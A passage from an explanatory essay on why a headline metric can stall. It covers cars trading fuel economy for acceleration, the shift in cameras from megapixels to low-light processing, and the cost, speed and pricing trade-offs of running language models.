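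The difference from Knittel comes mainly from these choices, not the data. When MacKenzie used nearly the same attributes as Knittel on Environmental Protection Agency data, he got almost the same result for 1980 to 2006, a year term of 0.503 compared with 0.512 for a matching version of Knittel's model. When he instead held acceleration, size and equipment constant, possible fuel use fell by 3.0 percent a year, compared with 1.9 percent in Knittel's study. Over the 26 years, MacKenzie's rate would have raised fuel economy to 2.2 times its 1980 level, compared with 1.65 times at Knittel's rate.

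The result also depends on the starting year. Actual fuel use per mile fell by about 50 percent from 1975 to 2009, which matches the possible reduction in the first row of the table. Measured from 1975, then, carmakers gave up no fuel economy. Knittel started in 1980, after five years in which cars had become much lighter, so his figures include the weight that cars later regained but not the weight they had lost before 1980.

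### Slower progress and a smaller share for fuel economy

*Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009* (MacKenzie and Heywood, 2015) finds that before 1990, technical progress could have reduced fuel use per mile by 5 percent a year, and about 80 percent of that reduction was achieved. From 1990 to 2009, the possible reduction was only 2.1 percent a year, and 34 percent of it was achieved. Most of the rest went into quicker acceleration and heavier equipment.

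These figures make it possible to compare redirected effort with slower progress as causes of the flat stretch:

| Scenario for 1990–2009 | Fall in fuel use per mile |
|---|---|
| Earlier pace, earlier share for fuel economy | 50% |
| Slower pace, earlier share | 27% |
| Earlier pace, smaller share | 21% |
| Slower pace, smaller share (what happened) | 11% |

Carmakers' choice of acceleration and equipment over fuel economy was only one of two large causes. Either one alone would have removed about half of the expected improvement.

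Redirected effort may partly explain the slower pace. Knittel found that the surface for cars moved fastest in years when gasoline was expensive and fuel-economy standards were tightening. MacKenzie tested the same idea with data on individual manufacturers and found some evidence that fuel prices matter, but little or none that the standards do. Work on quieter cabins or crash safety could also have taken engineers away from efficiency, and neither study would fully measure that work. But carmakers had also used up some large one-time savings. By 2009 almost every new car had a frameless body, and most had front-wheel drive.

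### The method's origin in jet engines

Alexander and Nelson fitted a trade-off surface to 47 American aircraft engines in their 1972 RAND report, and a paper followed in 1973. They rejected the usual practice of tracking one number, such as the pressure ratio, because designers choose it to suit an engine's purpose. Instead, they used regression to predict the date when an engine with given attributes would first pass the military's qualification test:

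$$\text{date} = -1187.5 + 156 \ln(\text{temperature}) + 18.8 \ln(\text{thrust}) - 26.5 \ln(\text{weight}) - 20.6 \ln(\text{fuel consumption}) + 11.7 \ln(\text{pressure}) + 13.0\,(\text{turboprop})$$

The date is counted in quarters from late 1942. Temperature is that of the gas entering the turbine, fuel consumption is per pound of thrust, and pressure is the highest air pressure from forward speed that the engine is built for. The last term applies only to engines that drive a propeller or shaft.

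All engines with the same predicted date lie on the same surface. An engine with 10 percent more thrust could weigh 7 percent more and still have the same date. Reducing fuel consumption alone by 10 percent would make the predicted date about half a year later. Alexander and Nelson could call an engine ahead of its time if it passed the test before its predicted date. The typical error was 9.6 quarters, though, so the equation is too imprecise to rank similar engines.

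Coccia notes that this approach closely resembles hedonic pricing, in which economists use a product's attributes to explain its price. The RAND method uses attributes to explain the calendar date instead, and Knittel's uses them to explain fuel economy. Knittel also gives each year its own term, so his surface can move quickly in one year and slowly in the next. Alexander and Nelson assumed that their surface moved steadily and kept its shape. They found no clear difference between the earlier and later halves of their sample, although progress seemed slightly faster in the last third of the period.

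Their surface left out cost, which they planned to add later. In *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*, Nelson and Timson (1974) used the predicted dates to help explain what military engines cost to develop and build.

### Testing the assumptions

Cost is a problem for Knittel too, because he had no data on how much carmakers spent on each vehicle. If they gradually spent more on engines and gearboxes, the resulting gains would appear in the year term as technical progress.

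Knittel used prices as a rough substitute for spending on fuel efficiency. The estimated gain for cars by 2006 fell from 67 percent to 62 percent when he added each car's price relative to others of the same year, to 65 percent when he added its price adjusted for inflation, and to 58 percent when he compared ordinary brands with luxury brands from the same company, such as Toyota and Lexus. These changes are small, but price is only a weak guide to that spending because it also reflects profit margins and features such as leather seats. Knittel adds that his main conclusion holds even if spending did rise, because carmakers built and sold the 2006 cars and could have built lighter, less powerful ones with the same technology and spending.

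Missing attributes are harder to deal with. After studying milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, concluded that omitted variables make measures of this kind unreliable, even though Alexander had helped to develop the method. For cars, the omissions probably hide progress more often than they exaggerate it. All-wheel drive, for example, increases fuel use even at the same weight, and Knittel does not control for it. He allows for lasting differences between manufacturers, which hardly changes his results, but this can't correct for features that spread through the whole industry.

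Estimates from other studies vary widely as well. For 1987 to 2004, MacKenzie's method gives possible fuel savings of 2.3 percent a year, but an earlier study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling found 0.7 percent.

Knittel's elasticities also come from comparing different models, and powerful cars may differ from weak ones in ways the data don't record. They might have wider tires, which waste fuel, or more advanced engines, which save it. The correlation between horsepower and fuel economy would then be a poor estimate of how much fuel a smaller engine would save in a particular car. Knittel accepts that the elasticities may be only correlations. In that case, he says, they show what buyers could have gained by choosing differently among the models already on sale.

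He tried two other methods that rely less on a fixed set of elasticities. In one, he used the trade-offs among models of 1980 to 1982 to predict the fuel economy of later cars, and attributed the gap between predicted and actual fuel economy to progress. The gain by 2006 was 53 or 86 percent, depending on the form of the equation. In the other, he compared each 2006 car with the four most similar cars of 1980, and found a gain of 61 percent. The same comparison gave erratic results for light trucks: a gain of 99 percent by 2004, 123 percent by 2005 and 98 percent by 2006. Technology is unlikely to have improved and worsened that fast. The results were probably erratic because few trucks of 1980 resembled the much more powerful ones of the 2000s.

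Computer simulations provide a better check because an engineer can change one attribute of a simulated car and leave the rest alone. MacKenzie cites simulations in which a car that is 10 percent heavier, with enough extra power to keep its acceleration, uses 6.9 percent more fuel, the same figure he gets from his regression on real cars. One set of simulations also closely matches his estimate of the extra fuel a quicker car needs, but another gives a larger increase. If the larger increase is right, carmakers gave up even more fuel economy for acceleration than he calculated.

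## Cameras: from more megapixels to better pictures in poor light

Annual sales of digital cameras overtook those of film cameras in 2000, according to Ohkawa's *Systematic Survey on Digital Still Cameras*. Shops and manufacturers sold digital cameras largely by their megapixel count, the number of millions of pixels in a picture. At first this was a useful guide. An 8 × 10 inch print from a 1.3-megapixel camera looks slightly fuzzy, while one from a 3-megapixel camera looks sharp, according to Low End Mac's *Busting the Megapixel Myth*.

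The megapixel count kept rising for another decade. According to Reviewed's *The Megapixel War Is Over*, the highest count in a compact camera at the yearly CES trade show was 12 megapixels in 2009, 14 in 2010 and 16 in 2011, and it was still 16 in 2012.

Some manufacturers had stopped adding megapixels earlier. Engadget's *Olympus exec declares "twelve megapixels is enough"* (2009) reported that in March 2009 Akira Watanabe of Olympus said 12 megapixels were enough for most customers. He said Olympus would instead work on colour, low light and dynamic range, the span from dark to bright that a camera can record in one picture. That October, Canon replaced its 14.7-megapixel PowerShot G10 with the 10-megapixel G11, which had a sensor of the same size. Harris's *Canon G11 compact loses five megapixels* reported that the G11 would cost £570, when the G10 was selling for about £360.

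The iPhone's main camera stayed at 8 megapixels for four years and then at 12 for seven, as the company's announcements from Apple (2011) to Apple (2022) show:

| Phone | Year | Megapixels | Change in the sensor or lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4S | 2011 | 8 | Gathers 73% more light than the iPhone 4 |
| iPhone 5s | 2013 | 8 | 15% larger sensor, wider lens opening |
| iPhone 6s | 2015 | 12 | 50% more pixels |
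| iPhone 14 | 2022 | 12 | Larger sensor and pixels |
| iPhone 14 Pro | 2022 | 48 | Sensor 65% larger than the 13 Pro's |

### Photons per pixel

Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. A pixel that receives $N$ photons on average will get about $\sqrt{N}$ more or fewer in any one exposure, and this variation appears in the picture as grain, or noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

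$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

Halving a pixel's width leaves it with a quarter of the area and a quarter of the photons, so its signal-to-noise ratio falls by half:

| | Original pixel | Half-width pixel | Four half-width pixels added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photons | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Random variation | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 20 | 10 | 20 |

In *Olympus declares 12 megapixels is enough*, a forum discussion, one photographer raised an objection based on the last column. He argued that shrinking the pixels makes each one worse, but not the whole picture. He would be right if photons were the only source of noise, because viewing the whole picture at a normal size averages neighbouring pixels.

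But the electronics also add some noise, $r$, every time they read a pixel:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}$$

Suppose $r$ is 3. In the example above, four small pixels together are only 3 percent worse than one large pixel. In a dark corner where the large pixel receives 16 photons, its ratio is 3.2, compared with 2.2 for the four small ones together. Extra pixels therefore do much more harm in a dim room than in sunlight.

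Canon said the G11 improved noise by up to two stops, meaning it could take an equally clean picture with as little as a quarter of the light. Each of its pixels was 47 percent larger than the G10's, which would account for only about half a stop. If Canon's figure is right, most of the improvement came from a better sensor and better processing, and the company could have achieved much of it without reducing the number of pixels.

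### Diffraction, screens and prints

Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc. The disc's diameter is

$$d = 2.44\,\lambda F$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $F$ the f-number, the focal length divided by the width of the opening. Canon's specifications imply that the G11's pixels were about 2.1 micrometres wide, and the G10's about 1.7. With the lens zoomed in fully, at f/4.5, a point of green light makes a disc 6 micrometres wide. That covers three pixels on the G11 and three and a half on the G10, so the G10's extra pixels mostly recorded the same blur in finer steps.

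The photography blog diglloyd complained in *Evolution of digital camera features* (2007) that zooming in could be enough to bring compact cameras to the diffraction limit. It also predicted that manufacturers would start to compete on overall image quality. The diffraction limit depends on the size of the sensor and the lens opening. In 2016 Hasselblad introduced a camera with a much larger, 50-megapixel sensor for nearly $9,000, according to Consumer Reports, but few buyers of compact cameras wanted anything that big or expensive.

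Most people also had no use for the extra detail. A 4K screen has 8.3 million pixels, so it can't show every pixel of a 12-megapixel photo at once. Kasson recalls a Kodak engineer showing him two 20 × 30 inch prints from the same negative, one enlarged optically and one made from a 6-megapixel file, and he found it hard to tell them apart. Detail also grows more slowly than the pixel count, since going from 12 to 16 megapixels adds only 15 percent more pixels along each side. People who crop their photos heavily do still benefit from more megapixels.

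Reviewed could not say whether the megapixel race had ended because buyers had learned better, because small sensors had no room for more pixels, or because natural disasters in Asia had disrupted supplies in 2011. The most likely reason seems to be that buyers already had enough detail, with diffraction reducing what further pixels could add. The disasters can explain little, because Olympus and Canon had changed course two years earlier. Noise is also a poor explanation for the 2012 plateau, because by then manufacturers had back-illuminated sensors, whose wiring sits behind the light-sensitive layer and blocks less light. Reviewed credits these sensors with solving most of the problems of high pixel counts.

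### Google's HDR+

Phone makers could enlarge the sensor and the lens opening only a little before the phone became too thick. Google's engineers instead gathered more light by taking several photos in quick succession and merging them. This multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by at most the square root of the number of frames, as *Stereoscopic Dark Flash for Low-light Photography* (2019) notes, so eight frames can improve it by a factor of up to 2.8. Merging is difficult because hands shake and people move between frames.

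Hasinoff, Sharlet and colleagues (2016), in *Burst photography for high dynamic range and low-light imaging on mobile cameras*, describe the system, which Google sold as HDR+ on its Nexus phones:

1. While the user aims, the software compares the view with about 4,500 scenes that the engineers had tuned by hand. It sets a deliberately short exposure, so that bright areas keep their detail.
2. When the user presses the shutter button, the phone takes two to eight frames with identical settings, each lasting at most a tenth of a second.
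3. The software picks the sharpest of the first three frames as the reference.
4. It divides the reference into small tiles and looks for the best match to each tile in every other frame, first in shrunken copies and then in larger ones.
5. It merges the matching tiles into the reference.
6. It removes remaining noise, brightens the shadows, corrects the colours and sharpens the result.

In the fifth step the software has to decide whether two tiles differ because of noise or because something moved. It splits each tile into coarse and fine detail and, at each level of detail, gives the other frame the weight

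$$w = \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{D^2 + c\,\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the difference from the reference, $\sigma^2$ the amount of noise expected at that brightness, and $c$ a constant that the engineers tuned. The reference supplies the rest. If $D^2$ is much smaller than $c\sigma^2$, the two frames count almost equally. If it is nine times larger, the other frame's weight falls to a tenth. A moving face therefore stays noisier than the wall behind it but doesn't leave a ghost.

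The phones had 12- or 13-megapixel sensors and produced photos of the same resolution. The megapixel count didn't reflect the processing behind each photo, which could involve 104 million pixels and take about four seconds in low light.

The tests were mostly visual. Hasinoff and colleagues put HDR+ photos next to ordinary single exposures from the same phone, including a church with stained glass, a room at candlelight level and a moving child. They also compared their merging method with three others. In a separate test, the automatic exposure came within 10 percent of a more careful measurement for 87 percent of shots. They did not report a blind test with viewers, and they concede that a technical paper can hardly prove a general claim of better pictures. They also cite high scores from independent reviewers and millions of photos a week without disastrous results. They published 3,640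 bursts so that others could check or improve on their work. HDR+ still did badly with fast movement in dim light, and in near-darkness the phone's focus and colour correction began to fail.

### Night Sight

HDR+ with more frames works down to about 3 lux, roughly the light of a candle. *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light* (Liba, Murthy and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google got to 0.3 lux, where people can barely see colour. Google had released this method in November 2018 as Night Sight, a camera mode on its Pixel phones.

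The first change was to let the exposure depend on movement. Before the user presses the button, the phone estimates how fast the image is moving by dividing the change in brightness at each point by how steeply brightness varies there. It then predicts $v$, the least movement likely in the next few frames, and aims for an exposure of

$$t = \frac{B}{v}$$

where $B$ is the acceptable blur in pixels. If $B$ were 4 and the image moved at 12 pixels a second, the exposure would be a third of a second, which is about the longest that Night Sight allows in the hand. If the motion sensor shows that the phone is on a tripod, the limit rises to one second. In very dark scenes the software accepts more blur to keep noise down.

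The phone then takes 6 to 13 frames within six seconds. The software maps the tiles that don't match between frames, so it can merge the frames more strongly where nothing moved and less strongly where something did. To correct colours under neon or candlelight, Google trained a model on 5,000 images for which professional photographers had chosen the most pleasing colour balance. The last step brightens the picture but keeps some shadows black, as painters of night scenes do, so it still looks like night.

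In one scene at 0.4 lux, Night Sight took 13 frames of 0.33 seconds each, while HDR+ took 6 of 0.14 seconds each. With the same sensor and lens, Night Sight collected five times as much light, which made the signal-to-noise ratio up to 2.3 times as high.

On a standard set of test images with added noise, Liba and colleagues' motion estimate was off by 0.62 pixels on average and took 3 milliseconds on a server processor. A neural network was slightly more accurate, at 0.55 pixels, but took 451 milliseconds. They also found that a new way of scoring errors reduced the average colour error by about 5 percent.

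Google's engineers judged the finished pictures by eye, adding one component at a time to HDR+ and comparing the results with pictures from three rival phones. They also used a Sony camera on a tripod to compare Night Sight's processing with a neural network that works from one frame. Night Sight's pictures had more detail, but it merged 13 frames to make them. Because the engineers were testing their own system, the results are better evidence that merging works than that Google's phones were the best. Focusing still failed almost half the time at 0.4 lux.

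Low-light photography is still improving quickly. *NTIRE 2026 Low-light Enhancement* (Khalin, Panshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in merging frames from 585 dark scenes. Ten teams beat the organisers' baseline, the best by 6.49 decibels, which corresponds to cutting the average squared error by more than three quarters.

### The jump to 48 megapixels

The iPhone 14 Pro has four times as many megapixels as its predecessor, but for most photos it combines each block of four pixels into one, a technique called pixel binning, and saves a 12-megapixel picture. According to *Apple iPhone 14 Pro review*, the pixels are 1.22 micrometres wide, or 2.44 when combined. The improvement in poor light comes from the larger sensor rather than the higher pixel count. The sensor is 65 percent larger than the previous model's, so each combined pixel collects light from an area 65 percent larger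 than one of the old pixels.

The small pixels are useful in good light. Photographers can save all 48 megapixels in Apple's ProRAW format, and a 2× zoom uses only the middle 12 megapixels of the sensor, so the phone doesn't have to enlarge the image digitally. It is less clear how much detail the small pixels add. At the lens's f/1.78 opening, diffraction spreads a point over about two of them. Each block of four also shares one colour filter, so the phone has to estimate some of the fine colour detail.

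Some Android phones have 108- or 200-megapixel sensors but combine every nine or sixteen pixels into one, which gives photos of about 12 megapixels. Apple raised its default photo resolution to 24 megapixels with the iPhone 15 in 2023. The resolution of everyday photos has therefore started rising again, but only modestly. The megapixel count in phone specifications has risen much more, and it now describes the sensor more than the picture.

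### Buyers who follow the number anyway

*Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies of how figures such as megapixel counts influence buyers. In the first three, people could experience the products directly, so the specifications added little or no information. These figures still changed people's preferences, even when participants considered the specifications uninformative.

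In one study, participants wrote the specifications themselves, based on their own experience of the products. According to *We've got your number* (2008), a University of Chicago summary, they still clearly favoured the products with higher specifications, but did not necessarily like them more afterwards. The last two studies found that specifications had less influence on how much people liked a product than on which one they chose.

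A camera maker could therefore win sales with a higher megapixel count even if its customers were no happier with their pictures. This probably kept makers adding pixels after the extra ones had stopped being useful, and it is one reason people keep watching an outdated number. Apple advertised the iPhone 14 Pro's "first-ever 48MP camera on iPhone", and in the same announcement called 12 megapixels a "practical" size for most photos.

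## AI models in use: price, speed and delay as competing goals

A language model's pretraining loss doesn't measure how much the model costs to run or how long its users wait. *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a 2024 paper on the economics of deployment, splits the wait into two parts. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the reply begin, and time per output token is the gap between one token and the next. At 100 milliseconds per token, text appears faster than most people can read it.

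Reasoning models make speed more valuable, because they may write thousands of tokens before answering. At 50 tokens a second, 6,000 tokens of reasoning take two minutes, and at 200 they take half a minute. Delays also add up for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, mentions agents that take 20 to 100 turns per task.

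Companies that run models also have limited computing capacity, and adding more is expensive. Between July and September 2026, computing cost the AI developer Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A smaller model lets a company serve more customers with the chips it has.

Providers usually quote separate prices per million input and output tokens. A model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its reply one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently. Output tokens cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average, according to *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a post by the makers of a price index covering 44 vendors.

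### Why faster service costs more

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. It then performs about two arithmetic operations with each one. Reading takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single request, so providers process many requests together and let them share each reading. This is called batching. In the simplest case that Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes, the time per token is

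$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes each one takes up, $B$ the bytes the chip can read per second, $b$ the number of requests in the batch and $C$ the operations the chip can perform per second.

A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each could run on an NVIDIA H100 that rents for $2 an hour. At the chip's peak rates, reading the parameters takes 21 milliseconds for each token, while the arithmetic for one request takes 0.07 milliseconds. Serving one user at a time would cost almost $12 per million tokens. About 300 requests can share each reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which cuts the cost to 4 cents per million tokens without slowing any user's request.

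Each user then gets 47 tokens a second. To go faster, the provider can split the model across several chips, so that each one reads only some of the parameters. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. For a model with 80 layers and a batch of 300, Erdil's equations give these results:

| Chips | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
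|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 3.9 cents |
| 4 | 168 | 4.4 cents |
| 16 | 308 | 9.6 cents |
| 64 | 208 | 57 cents |

Going from 4 chips to 16 raises the speed by 83 percent and more than doubles the cost. With 64 chips the service is slower and more expensive, so a given model on a given type of chip has a maximum speed. Below that maximum, a provider can offer the same model at several speeds and prices.

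Real services cost more than this. Each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, which other users' requests usually can't share. The chip must also read this cache for every new token. Larger batches therefore slow users down, and a provider can offer more speed at a higher cost per token by using smaller ones. In Erdil's full model, which includes the cache, running Llama 3 70B at 107 tokens a second costs 27 cents per million tokens. Agents make the problem worse because their conversations are long. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, their caches can strain the chips' fast memory, so providers have to move some of the data to slower storage.

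Buyers seem to value speed highly. To match what providers were offering in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value grows with roughly the cube of speed, so a token delivered twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. That estimate depends on a simplified model of costs and customers.

Engineers can also improve speed without changing what the model writes. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, and the large model's pretraining loss stays the same. If the draft is four tokens long and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, a pass yields about three tokens on average instead of one. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B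 at a fixed cost per token.

### The Chinchilla formula

The size of a model affects both its loss and the cost of running it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $B$ is now a fitted constant. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited text. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

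Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training data should grow in about equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was trained with the same compute but had four times as many parameters and much less training text. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations for every token it reads or writes, regardless of how much text the developer used in training.

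### Smaller models trained on more text

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore looked for the cheapest way to reach a given loss when customers will use the model heavily. They minimised the total

$$6ND_{\text{training}} + 2ND_{\text{inference}}$$

while holding the loss fixed, using the Chinchilla values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.336$ and $\beta = 0.283$. One of their examples compares two models that will each process 5 trillion tokens for customers:

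| | Chinchilla-style model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 16.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 3.27 trillion |
| Predicted loss | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Training operations | 2.81 × 10²³ | 3.22 × 10²³ |
| Inference operations | 3.00 × 10²³ | 1.64 × 10²³ |
| Total operations | 5.81 × 10²³ | 4.86 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 15 percent more compute to train but 16 percent less overall. It makes up for its extra training after about 1.5 trillion tokens of use.

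The savings are larger in dollars, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic per hour when generating text than during training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak rate in training and 1 percent when generating. Under those assumptions, the cheapest choice is a model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 12.1 trillion tokens, which lowers total cost by 58 percent. One percent is pessimistic for a busy provider with large batches, so the usual saving is probably smaller.

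These choices raise the loss only slightly for a given amount of training compute. The formula predicts that spending the 16.4-billion-parameter model's training compute in the Chinchilla proportions would lower the loss by about 0.006. For the 8.6-billion-parameter model, the difference is 0.03. By comparison, giving the developer of the 30-billion-parameter model ten times the training compute would lower the loss by about 0.08. Training a small model for longer can therefore explain only a small part of a long plateau in loss. Spending much less compute on pretraining would have a larger effect.

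The formula probably makes long training look better than it is. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, one of them on 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling in every case, but more slowly than a formula fitted only to shorter runs would predict. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute grew between the models used to fit it and the models it had to predict.

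Developers have put small models through long training runs even though they have to guess future demand before training begins, and a model that few people use will never recoup the cost of the extra training. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

### Distillation and sparse models

A developer can also improve a small model by training it on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of a frontier model that writes out high-quality reasoning for a smaller model to imitate. The smaller model needs fewer operations per token. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so their scores may exaggerate how much of the large model's ability they retain.

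Sparse models save arithmetic in another way. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If each token passes through one in eight experts, such a layer needs an eighth of the arithmetic of an ordinary layer with the same number of parameters.

The saving in memory reads is much smaller when the model processes many requests together, because different requests need different experts. The chips read an eighth of the expert parameters for one request, but about 88 percent for 16 requests that choose experts at random. Sparse models therefore work best with large batches. Erdil calculates that an efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, uses 54 chips and a batch of 247, at $1.10 per million tokens.

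Engineers can use a better architecture to reach a lower loss with the same compute, or the same loss with less compute. DeepSeek used much of the gain to reduce compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pretrained model of its time but needed a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3, the next best. DeepSeek's engineers had improved the mixture-of-experts design, made the cache smaller and trained the model to predict several tokens at once.

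### How fast prices have fallen

In March 2023 OpenAI charged an average of $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4. Less than two years later, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for 18 cents. These figures come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which tracked the price of the cheapest model able to reach a given score. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

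Later studies found rates within or below that range. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that prices have fallen 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in maths, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and cites a study by Erol and colleagues with very different rates for two maths tests. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

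| Fixed level of performance | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40-fold |
| Artificial Analysis data, year to August 2026 | about 30-fold |
| MATH 500 (competition maths) | 24.5-fold |
| Roodman's five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding | 5- to 10-fold |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition maths) | 3.2-fold |

The studies cover different years and measure price differently. Some use the price per token, while others use the full cost of answering a question, including the reasoning. Harder problems need longer reasoning, which probably explains the gap between the two maths tests.

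Individual examples can show steeper price falls than the averages. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at $0.30 per question. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same at $0.0004 per question, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

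Small models account for many of the sharpest price drops. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens. Two months later it released GPT-4o mini, which matched the larger model's score on MATH 500 at 26 cents per million tokens.

The price of a model tier falls much more slowly than the price of a fixed capability. Du (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fell by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Vendors keep replacing the model in each tier with a better one, so customers who stay in the same tier get much of the progress as higher quality.

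Better hardware explains only part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If inference costs fell in proportion, other improvements would still have to cut them almost 9-fold each year to reach Roodman's 13-fold fall. But the arithmetic rates of new chips may understate what they can do for agents. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

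Providers can also cut prices by accepting lower profits. But Erdil found that in 2024 the fastest providers of open models seemed to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so they could not have cut prices even tenfold just by giving up their margins. Most of the fall in their prices must have come from cheaper ways to run models and from smaller models that performed as well as older, larger ones.

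### Is the cost of reasoning a lasting burden?

A developer pays for training once, but long reasoning adds to the cost of every request. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress in reasoning models therefore creates a persistent expense. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs to benefit.

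Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on the AIME maths contest rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord adds that the well-known charts of how long a task AI agents can complete don't show what the work costs.

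Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning. But it expects the cost of any given capability to fall quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard maths benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it will cost $500 two years later.

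Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and there were few data points. Better algorithms can also make reinforcement learning more productive. In one study, as compute increased, a newer method improved scores more than twice as fast as an older one.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer tasks take more compute but also take people more hours, so a rising bill per task doesn't by itself make AI less competitive with human labour. According to the post, most of the progress in 2025 probably did not come from spending more on inference relative to the cost of human work, though some advances in competition maths probably did.

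Roodman's later estimate of 13-fold a year strengthens Epoch AI's case for tasks that stay the same, although it covers test questions and games, not long agent tasks. Ord's concern applies more to customers who always want the newest capability. They move on to harder tasks before the old ones become cheap, so their bills can stay high even as each task gets cheaper.

Longer outputs give developers more reason to choose small models. If reasoning raised the use of the two models in Sardana and colleagues' example tenfold, from 5 trillion tokens to 50 trillion, the smaller model's saving in total compute would grow from 16 percent to 40 percent. An even smaller model would save more.

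## How to tell redirected effort from a ceiling

AI developers gain a lot from making models cheaper and faster to run, but that motive doesn't prove that redirected effort caused a flat stretch. Six kinds of evidence help distinguish redirected effort from a performance ceiling: progress in other attributes, special builds, spending, buyers' choices, the response to prices and rules, and the distance to a theoretical limit. Any one of them can mislead on its own.

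### Other attributes and special builds

If the rest of the trade-off surface is still moving outward, engineers are still making progress on something. Knittel's surface for cars kept moving outward while fuel economy was almost flat. But progress elsewhere doesn't prove that the flat metric could have improved too, as the drone with the stretched surface shows. If improvement in the other attributes slows at the same time, as it did for the energy efficiency of chips, a common constraint is likely.

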